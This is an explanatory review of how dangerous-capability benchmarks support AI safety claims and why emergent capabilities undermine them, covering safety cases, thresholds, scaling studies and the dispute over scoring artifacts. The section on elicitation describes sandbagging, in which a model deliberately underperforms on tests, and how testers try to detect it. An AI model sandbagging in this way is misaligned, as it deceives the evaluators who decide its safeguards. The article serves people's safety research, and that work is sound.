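# Benchmark evaluation as a basis for AI safety claims, and the problem of emergent capabilities

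## How a test score becomes a safety claim

In a benchmark evaluation, researchers give an AI model a fixed set of tasks, score the results by a fixed rule, and compare the score with those of other models. Benchmarks were first used to track progress in areas such as translation, mathematics and programming. Since 2023, the companies that train the largest general-purpose models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have also used test results to argue about safety. They argue, roughly, that causing a given severe harm requires certain abilities, that testers looked for those abilities in the model and did not find them, and that the model is therefore safe to release with respect to that harm. One reason to doubt this argument is that some abilities have appeared in large models when smaller ones showed no sign of them. Researchers call these emergent capabilities, and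 they make it hard to know what the next model will be able to do before it is built.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or guiding an amateur through the production of a pathogen. It does not test whether the model would use that ability harmfully, which Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, assign to "alignment evaluations". They expected these to be harder to build, because testers need assurance that the model will behave well in a range of situations they cannot foresee. As a rule of thumb, they treated a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it misbehaved by itself.

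If a developer can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it does not need to settle what the model or its users want. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) distinguish this inability claim (the system cannot do X, even with no safeguards) from a control claim (it cannot do X given the safeguards) and a trustworthiness claim (it could do X but reliably won't). They built their template around inability because they considered it the simplest and best understood.

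Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a report on a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's (2025) card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, covers tests before release, behaviour around violations of the usage policy, and safety when the models operate a computer. A safety case goes further, giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It must explain why the evidence supports that claim. The format comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a difficulty in applying it to AI: engineers specify what an aircraft control system does before they build it, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after they have trained it. AI safety cases therefore have to rely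 on testing for evidence that design documents provide in other industries.

### Where the practice came from

Shevlane and his co-authors, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, proposed in 2023 that developers test for dangerous capabilities during training and again before release, and let the results inform or bind their decisions. By then, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude, before their wider release, for the ability to spread and sustain copies of themselves. Shevlane and his colleagues called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and listed emergence and too much faith in test results among its limitations.

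Anthropic made the idea company policy in September 2023 with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic 2023). The policy relies on capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which a developer promises to strengthen safeguards or halt. Anthropic committed to pausing training if a model's abilities were about to exceed what the existing safeguards could handle. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, counts twelve companies with published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

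Developers mostly define the thresholds in words. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Google DeepMind identifies foreseeable routes to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow those routes.

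### From score to decision in an invented cyber test

A developer uses the score to infer what the model can do under test conditions, then what it could do in the world, then where it stands relative to the threshold, and finally whether to release it. The hypothetical example below is loosely modelled on the template by Goemans and colleagues. Its numbers are invented, and italics mark the assumptions behind each of the four inferences.

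Suppose a developer has promised stricter safeguards for any model that could help a technically minded amateur find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a junior security professional can. The developer cannot test this on a real power grid, so it uses proxy tasks, which are safe to run and should track the dangerous ability. It chooses 40 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. Amateurs with an internet connection solve 4 of the 40 on average, and junior professionals solve 18. The developer sets its warning threshold at 12 to leave some margin. The model, working alone, solves 7.

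For that 7 to represent what the model can do on such tasks, *the test must have run correctly*, with working tools, correct scoring and no refusals by the model. Anthropic warned in 2023 that training a model to be harmless can make it decline dangerous tasks it is able to do. *The elicitation must also have been good enough.* Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through better prompts, more attempts, further training, or a better scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated tries. For the most serious threats, Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers keep refining these methods until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. Finally, *the model must not be holding back on purpose*, which researchers call sandbagging. The main check is to train the model on examples of successful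 solutions, though this can also miss an ability. The template offers no evidence for its assumption that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways for a model to score below its ability.

The next inference, from 40 exercises to real infrastructure, requires more assumptions. *Anyone able to carry out the attack must also be able to do well on the exercises.* *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes this the central condition on a proxy task, because a low score is not reassuring if some unanticipated route to the harm bypasses the tested skills. *The developer must have thought of the relevant kinds of attack.* Nobody can build a test for types of cyberattack that have not been seen yet, so the template proposes monitoring for them after release. *Attackers must be unable to get more out of the model than the testers did.* This is doubtful if the attacker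 is a state with its own secret collection of software flaws to train the model on. *An amateur working with the model must do no better than the model alone.* Otherwise, the developer needs a separate trial with human participants.

A test score can also overstate the danger, because a model could have a harmful capability and still do no damage. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, separates a model's potential from realised harm, which also depends on where the model is deployed, what the user intends and what filters are applied to its output.

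To place the model below the threshold, the developer has to assume that 12 out of 40 is a fair numerical equivalent of the wording in its policy. The human scores help, but study volunteers don't have a real attacker's motives or constraints, and a company with a launch date has some incentive to pick tasks its model does badly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) names justifying the choice of capabilities and thresholds as a core challenge for any inability argument. In 2023, Anthropic's policy defined one threshold as a score of 50 percent aggregate success on a list of tasks related to autonomous replication. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the company cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and recommends that developers make a strong overall argument for safety instead. This is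 probably a more honest account of how the judgement works, but it gives outsiders less to check.

Seven is below twelve, so the developer releases the model without the stricter safeguards. It assumes that *the ability will stay absent for as long as people use the model*, even if customers train it further or connect it to new tools. *Safety Cases* (2024) treats this as a claim that needs its own support. The assumption matters most if the developer lets anyone download the model, because it cannot take the copies back. Finally, *the remaining risk must be acceptable*, a value judgement that Goemans and colleagues deliberately leave out of their template.

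Other test designs rely on different assumptions. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three approaches. A bottleneck assessment, which the invented test resembles, checks for a skill that experts think stands between an attacker and the harm. A relative assessment takes much less work. If the new model scores below an older one that the developer judged safe to release, the developer judges the new model safe too, repeating any mistake in the earlier judgment. In a threat simulation, people or models attempt large parts of the whole scenario. The developer no longer has to assume that a particular skill is the bottleneck, but simulations take far more time and expert labour, and their realism is limited.

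### What a success proves and what a failure proves

If the invented model had solved 30 of the 40 challenges, it would be hard to deny that it can solve challenges of this sort, unless it had seen the answers in training. Solving 7 leaves much more uncertainty about what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on a model's abilities, but a failure sets no upper bound, because a different prompt, tool or round of training might have produced a success.

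*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a seemingly opposite view from a researcher named Righetti, that a model that fails a dangerous-capability evaluation is likely to be safe, whereas one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different inferences. Barnett and Thiergart discuss how a score relates to the ability to do the tasks, and for that inference a success is the more reliable result. Righetti is discussing how the tasks relate to the harm. Someone who cannot answer basic questions about biology is very unlikely to build a biological weapon, but many people who can answer them could not build one either. To claim from a failed evaluation that a model cannot cause the harm, one must infer both that it cannot do the tasks and that this inability rules out the harm.

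Developers can make the inference from tasks to harm more reliable by choosing tasks that a model must be able to pass if it has the dangerous ability. Failing such a test, called a rule-out evaluation, then counts as evidence that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum*, for example, has a section of "rule-out evaluations" for the biological risks of Anthropic's fourth safety level. *Safety Cases* adds a step to guard against hidden ability: developers try to train the model quickly to do the tasks and see whether it still fails.

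A developer can make sure that a dangerous model would pass a test by making the tasks much easier than the harm itself. But the easier the tasks, the sooner harmless models pass them too, and the results are then no longer useful evidence of either safety or danger. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also said it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research. A developer in this position can look for harder tests or strengthen its safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out the need for them.

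Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that evaluations cannot be the main basis for safety because they do not establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. For misuse by people, though, they accept a weaker condition, that testers find whatever an attacker could get out of the model rather than everything it could do. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version without safety training. A careful claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore seems achievable in principle when the attackers are amateurs, although Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations are careful enough. Such a claim is much harder to defend when the attacker is a well-funded state or the model is available for download. If the worry is that the model itself might act harmfully, outdoing human attackers is not enough, because the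 model could use abilities that its testers never found.

### Warning signs, and why emergence matters

According to Barnett and Thiergart, safety cases built on evaluations often rely on two premises. The first is that a model that fails the test cannot do the harm, and the second is that weaker warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does. All the assumptions in the invented case support the first premise.

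Developers need the warning signs because they cannot test continuously. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that they instead leave a safety buffer, so that the warning comes while the model is still some way below the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy measured this buffer in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a given level of ability would have required if training methods had not improved. The policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, and the warning was meant to come at least a factor of 6 in effective compute before the model became dangerous.

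Suppose the warning signs appear at an effective compute of W, so the danger is expected at 6W. In the worst case, the developer tests just below W and sees nothing, then finds the signs at the next test, just below 4W. Effective compute can still grow by a factor of about 1.5 during the evaluation before the model becomes dangerous. But if the true gap is a factor of 3, the model becomes dangerous at 3W, before the next test. If the warning signs and the dangerous ability arrive together, perhaps because both depend on some third skill, there is no gap and testing more often would not help.

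Nobody has a good way of measuring the gap in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. It had used rough estimates instead. It considered the risk minimal for the time being, reasoning that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

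That basis fails when a capability is emergent. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' performance would not have predicted it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers dispute whether the jumps are real or partly a product of how performance is scored. Suppose the hypothetical developer's previous model, with a quarter of the effective compute, solved 6 challenges and the current one solves 7. A straight extrapolation gives about 8 for the next model, well below the alarm threshold of 12. If the skill is emergent, the next model might solve 25, and the developer could not have told from the first two scores which would happen. The developer could still catch the jump by testing the finished model before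 release, provided that it has the right test and elicits the ability. That test may come too late if someone steals the model beforehand, or if the model could do harm while the developer is training it or using it internally.

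## Scaling studies of whether capabilities appear abruptly

Most of the evidence for emergent capabilities comes from studies that give the same tasks to language models of different sizes. Developers often train several versions of a model that differ in the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Researchers plot each version's score against its size to see whether the curve rises steadily or stays flat and then rises sharply.

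The models in the best-known studies date from 2020 to 2022 and were far weaker than current ones. The dispute over how to interpret their scaling curves still matters because the same measurement problems arise with any model.

### Tasks that only the larger models could do

Wei and colleagues counted a task as emergent if models did about as well as random guessing up to some size and much better beyond it. They collected examples from several model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. In most of the tests, the prompt contained a few solved problems followed by a new one, and the model got no extra training on the task.

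| Task | First model clearly above chance | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
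| Word in Context, telling apart the senses of a word | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Some prompting methods also helped only when models were large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps before answering, helped LaMDA with mathematical word problems only at 68 billion parameters or more.

Many of the examples came from BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark). According to Quanta Magazine, 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks, which range from physics to guessing a film from emojis. The organisers wanted tasks they believed language models could not do. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) recounts that when the benchmark came out in 2022, the best models averaged under 20 on a scale where human experts would score close to 100.

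Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. Scores rose smoothly with model size on 58 tasks, while 25 tasks emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 emerged only with PaLM. No model beat chance on another 45, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, for instance because they had too few questions. In total, 67 tasks, or about a third, were emergent, slightly more than the 58 that improved smoothly. Deciding what counted as "near random" took some judgement, and two of the researchers had to agree on every task they labelled emergent.

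Wei and colleagues also looked for the kinds of task most prone to emergence and found no clear trend. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share of emergent tasks, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples were in arithmetic. No model could do 45 of the tasks, including Python programming challenges, mathematical induction and sudoku, and the researchers named such tasks as the prime candidates for future emergence. GPT-4 later did about as well as people or better on 17 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench.

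Results on the Word in Context benchmark are a reason for caution about inability claims. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and they proposed building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM then beat chance with the usual architecture and about eight times GPT-3's compute, so more scale was enough to overcome a failure that had a plausible technical explanation.

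The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed either. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, despite having fewer parameters and using less compute than either. Better training data might explain this, but nobody tested the possible causes separately because that would have been too expensive. A developer therefore can't treat the amount of compute at which another company's model acquired an ability as a safe limit for its own models.

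### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Scores on single tasks jumped around, but pretraining loss, a more general measure of the same kind of model, fell along a simple curve as developers added parameters, data and compute together. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, and the formula fitted to the curve is called a scaling law. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that developers could predict a large model's loss before paying to train it, but could not predict what the model would be able to do.

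Ganguli and colleagues compare a model's performance on a single task to daily weather, which is harder to predict than seasonal averages. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while average performance hardly changes. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 versions with under 6 billion parameters were right less than 1 percent of the time, the 13-billion-parameter version 8 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80 percent. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, all Gopher versions with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60 percent. Ganguli and colleagues warn that harmful abilities might appear in the same way and be hard to anticipate.

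The large gaps in size between models make it hard to tell how abrupt these jumps were. Based on Wei and colleagues' compute figures, the largest Gopher model used about 43 times as much compute as the next largest, and the largest GPT-3 model used about 14 times as much as the 13-billion-parameter version. The original plots have no points in between. If a developer had tested at every fourfold increase in compute, as in Anthropic's 2023 policy, it would have run two extra tests within the Gopher gap and one within the GPT-3 gap, and might have seen scores starting to climb.

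Ganguli and colleagues also describe an example without this problem, a set of Google models that write programs. Doubling the size from 68 to 138 billion parameters raised the share of generated programs that solved a given problem from 6 to 13 percent, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

### The argument that scoring rules create the jumps

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that models improve smoothly and that the researcher's choice of scoring rule makes the improvement look sudden. Their argument starts from the fact that a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token.

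Suppose that the average loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so larger models have lower loss. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct one. The probability p of getting a token right is therefore:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

This also rises smoothly, towards 1. Now suppose that an answer is K tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p multiplied by itself K times:

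accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^K

Token edit distance, a less strict metric, counts the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. Its expected value is about K × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

The same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps that must all succeed. For a task of 30 steps:

| Chance of success at each step | Expected failures in 30 steps | Chance that all 30 steps succeed | Chance that 3 steps all succeed |
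|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% | 51% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% | 86% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% | 97% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.95 halves the number of failed steps each time and roughly halves the loss, which is the kind of steady progress a scaling law describes. But if researchers record only whether the whole 30-step task succeeded, the score rises from 0.1 percent to 4 percent to 21 percent, and the next large improvement takes it to 74 percent. On a three-step task, the same models would show unremarkable gains.

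Schaeffer and colleagues add that small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with 0.80 accuracy per step would have about an 88 percent chance of solving none of 100 such problems, and would then look completely incapable. The rise looks even sharper when there are few large models to plot.

Multiple-choice tests need a slightly different explanation, because the answer can be a single token. A model usually scores a point if it assigns its highest probability to the correct option. It could raise that probability from 0.10 to 0.29 and still score zero if it assigns 0.30 to a wrong option. A small further increase would then give it the full point.

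#### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this account on GPT-3 and its InstructGPT variants, using four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. On answers four or five digits long, accuracy showed the familiar jump as model size increased. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula implies.

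Their second test used published BIG-bench results. If emergence belonged to particular tasks and models, it should appear under most reasonable scoring rules. For each combination of task, rule and model family, they computed an emergence score, which is large when the total rise is much bigger than the typical change between neighbouring models. At most 5 of the 39 preferred scoring rules in BIG-bench showed possible emergence. In the tasks that Wei had labelled by hand, it appeared under 4 rules. The multiple-choice rule above and exact string match, which requires the output to be identical to the target, accounted for more than 92 percent of those cases. For LaMDA, they replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

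I find the 92 percent figure less telling than it looks.

The figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-bench tasks that use those two scoring rules, since widely used rules will account for many of the emergent cases whatever causes the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-bench often scores the same task under several rules, and the other rules didn't show jumps.

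For the third test, they tried to create emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures reconstructed with an error below a fixed cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar results with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly. This establishes that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not that scoring rules produced all the jumps in language models.

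Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities and that their claim concerned the ones already reported. They also conceded that their derivation treats errors on different tokens as independent when they are not, although this approximation matched the published curves fairly well. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) argues that the 2023 derivation fails when a model always picks its most likely token or chooses among its top few, and derives similar S-shaped curves for those cases from smooth token-level changes.

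### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, replied to the criticism in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that for many tasks the strict rule measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is not much use. He agreed that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the strict score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

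"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) reported that on six emergent BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved with model size even while the ordinary score stayed near chance. The smaller models were therefore improving in a way the score did not show, but the researchers could not use the loss to predict when the score would rise sharply. In a task that involved transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss curve also bent sharply. On three tasks that required written answers, scores that gave partial credit jumped at the same model size as scores under the strict rule.

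Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, with the same architecture, method of splitting text into tokens, and mix of English and Chinese training text, and tested them on 12 datasets. For the three main models, they tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens of training, which filled in the gaps that made the older curves hard to read.

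Models with the same pretraining loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on. Training compute predicted scores less well. On eight of the twelve datasets, scores improved from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

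Du and colleagues checked the two exam benchmarks with continuous measures. The probability that models gave to the correct answer also stayed flat and then rose at the threshold. The Brier score, on which lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this was not real progress. On a four-option test, a model that always assigns all its probability to option A has an expected Brier score of 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the level of guessing, and the models scored below it only at the threshold.

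Du and colleagues suspect the same thing happened in the LaMDA analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues. They guess that those Brier scores were divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model beat random guessing on the four tasks shown. The 2022 paper reports a related result: on three multiple-choice tasks, the average probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as models grew, and separated only at the size where accuracy rose. So a measure can improve smoothly while the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

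Schaeffer and colleagues had described emergent abilities as both sharp and unpredictable. In the curves from Du and colleagues, scores climbed gradually once they rose above chance, but nothing in the flat part of the curve indicated when the climb would start. Frequent testing therefore helps developers notice an ability as it develops much more than it helps them predict when it will appear.

The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this set of models, because loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. The continuous measures covered the exam questions but not the mathematics problems. Du and colleagues also say that further thresholds are not guaranteed at larger scales. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), discussed in the next section, provides some support from a different design. It reports that models trained on small synthetic tasks still fall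 into separate groups of successes and failures under a continuous measure.

### How often scores follow a predictable curve

Both sides of this dispute concentrate on tasks where something odd happened. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how common predictable improvement is across a broader set. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study of scaling and checked whether each score followed a simple formula:

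score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

The constants a, b and c are fitted to the data. If the formula holds, plotting the score against the transformed loss gives a straight line, which a researcher can extend to larger models. This worked for 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent.

The other 28 failed in different ways. On some, larger models did worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. On others, scores rose and then fell, fell and then rose, scattered too widely around a trend, or showed no trend. The rest showed breakthroughs, where scores stayed flat and then rose steeply. Only this last pattern is emergence in the usual sense, so the 61 percent figure is not the share of abilities that are emergent. But the other patterns also make it hard for developers to forecast scores.

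Lourie and colleagues also found that the curve depends on seemingly minor choices. Researchers comparing models with different training data need a common text on which to measure loss. Switching this text from web pages to computer code reversed which of two training datasets looked better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. They also compared ten tasks that two research projects had both used, and three gave different patterns in the two projects. Scores on a common-sense test followed a clean curve in one project and went up and down in the other, which had used fewer answer options.

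Results on BoolQ, a reading test, differed because the models in the project with the clean common-sense curve covered too narrow a range of loss to show a trend. Those models had 20 million to 1 billion parameters. Some of the other irregular curves might also straighten out with a wider range of loss or more data. Lourie and colleagues say that their two data sources could share unknown biases, and that better methods may make scaling laws for tasks more reliable. The 39 percent figure is a good reason to check each curve before relying on it, but it is not an estimate of how often forecasts of dangerous abilities would fail, because the tasks were ordinary academic benchmarks.

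### Smooth progress towards all-or-nothing harms

A safety case can still be unsound when a jump in measured capability came from the scoring rule, because many serious harms also require every step to succeed. Someone trying to make a pathogen has to get every essential step right, and an intruder who reaches the last barrier of a power company's network but can't pass it has not shut off the power. For these harms, a strict score is closer to the danger than a partial-credit score is. Other harms come in degrees, such as fraud, or an intrusion that leaks some data before it fails.

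In the 30-step example, a model that improves from 0.90 to 0.99 per step goes from succeeding once in about 24 attempts to succeeding in three out of four. The improvement is steady when measured by step, but it is also a sudden change in the danger of the whole attack. Willison (2026), a software developer, described something like this in the coding models of November 2025, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5. He thought they had improved incrementally but crossed "an invisible capability line" that made much harder problems solvable. This is one user's impression, not a measurement, but it is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

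The argument by Schaeffer and colleagues is useful in practice because it gives developers something to track before the whole attack works. A developer could score each step separately, as in some of the simulated network attacks covered later, and raise the alarm when scores reach 0.90 instead of waiting for complete successes. The developer would have to know which steps matter and have a test for each one before the dangerous model exists. This is easier for a familiar kind of cyberattack than for a route to harm that nobody has thought of.

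Even with the right measure, the forecast can be rough. If the developer estimates that its next model will succeed at 95 percent of the steps, give or take 2 percentage points, the predicted success rate for the whole task runs from 11 to 40 percent. The forecast also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. A model might succeed at only 80 percent of the steps. If new software lets it detect every failure and retry that step once, with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 96 percent and its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1 to 29 percent, without any change to the model. Real systems won't detect every failure, so the gain would usually be smaller, but a curve fitted to model size alone would not predict it.

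Developers could instead track one general measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that companies compare pretraining loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. The post gives OpenAI's own figures as log-perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. These numbers come from a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, so they can't be compared with the 2.2 threshold that Du and colleagues found.

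The rate at which loss falls can also change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one. A developer that had planned its tests and safeguards around the older trend would have far less time than it expected.

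A general measure also doesn't show which abilities a model will gain, and a safety case about biological weapons or cyberattacks depends on that. Pretraining loss also doesn't capture everything that makes a model more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. A developer tracking only pretraining loss would have had no warning of the improvement.

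## Training experiments and forecasts of new capabilities

Most scaling studies train one model at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of luck. A developer starts with random numbers in the model's parameters and feeds in the training text in random order. A setting called the random seed determines both. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models, and researchers have begun to check how often one model learns something the other doesn't.

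### One recipe, different abilities

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models on addition, with 200 models at each size that differed only in their random seed. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so a model could pass only if it had learned a method that works beyond the lengths it had seen.

The smallest models all failed. Above a certain size, the models split into a group that did badly on the long sums and a group that did well. As size increased further, the share of successful models and the average score rose gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size. A researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have reported a sudden new ability, though with some seeds, scores on the same task rose steadily.

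In a hypothetical example, the chance that a training run learns a skill is 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent at four successive model sizes. A developer that trains one model per size has a 63 percent chance of seeing the skill in neither of the two smallest models, and would then be surprised if it appeared in the third. Training five models at the second size would give the developer an 83 percent chance of seeing the skill at least once. The share of small models that learn the skill is therefore a possible warning sign, but estimating it takes more than one run per size.

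The split into two groups might have come from the scoring, since the test gave no credit for a partly correct sum. Zhao and colleagues checked this by using the model's loss on the worst token in each answer, a measure that changes smoothly as the model improves, and still found the two groups.

Training 80 large language models from scratch would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exams. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the text, the models with 0.5 billion parameters again split into two groups. Some scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, and the rest scored 25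 percent (the level of guessing) or more. All 80 models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25 percent or higher.

The models in this experiment mostly gained the ability to answer in the right format, which is far from expert knowledge. Their overall training loss formed a single smooth cluster and did not show that only some of them had learned the format. A general measure like this can therefore fail to show that a model has gained a specific ability.

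Chance sometimes still affected larger models. In another experiment, small models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules. Models with three layers scored about 70 percent on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most models with six layers scored 100 percent, and a few scored zero. The larger models each applied one rule consistently, but the random seed determined which one.

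A claim that a model lacks a capability therefore applies only to that trained model. If a developer repeats the training run with a new random seed, it can't assume that the new model also lacks the capability, even if both models have the same size, training data and loss.

### What changes inside a model when an ability appears

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that contains components called attention heads. At each token, a head gives a weight to every earlier token and passes on information from those with high weights. These weights form the head's attention pattern. If a text contains the code K7Q and later K7, two heads can together supply the missing Q. One records, at each character, which character came just before it. The other uses this record to find the character that followed the first 7, and copies it. If either head has the wrong pattern,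 the copying fails.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for when such patterns form. They used Pythia, a set of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The tasks were simple: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence was the recipient. They counted a model as having the ability once it gave the correct next token the highest probability.

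That probability stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model. The timing varied widely with the seed. On the copying task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned earlier on average. Because the researchers tracked a probability, a strict scoring rule can't explain the jumps. But each jump was on a single example, and a model learned different examples of the same task at different times, so a benchmark score averaged over many examples would probably rise more gradually.

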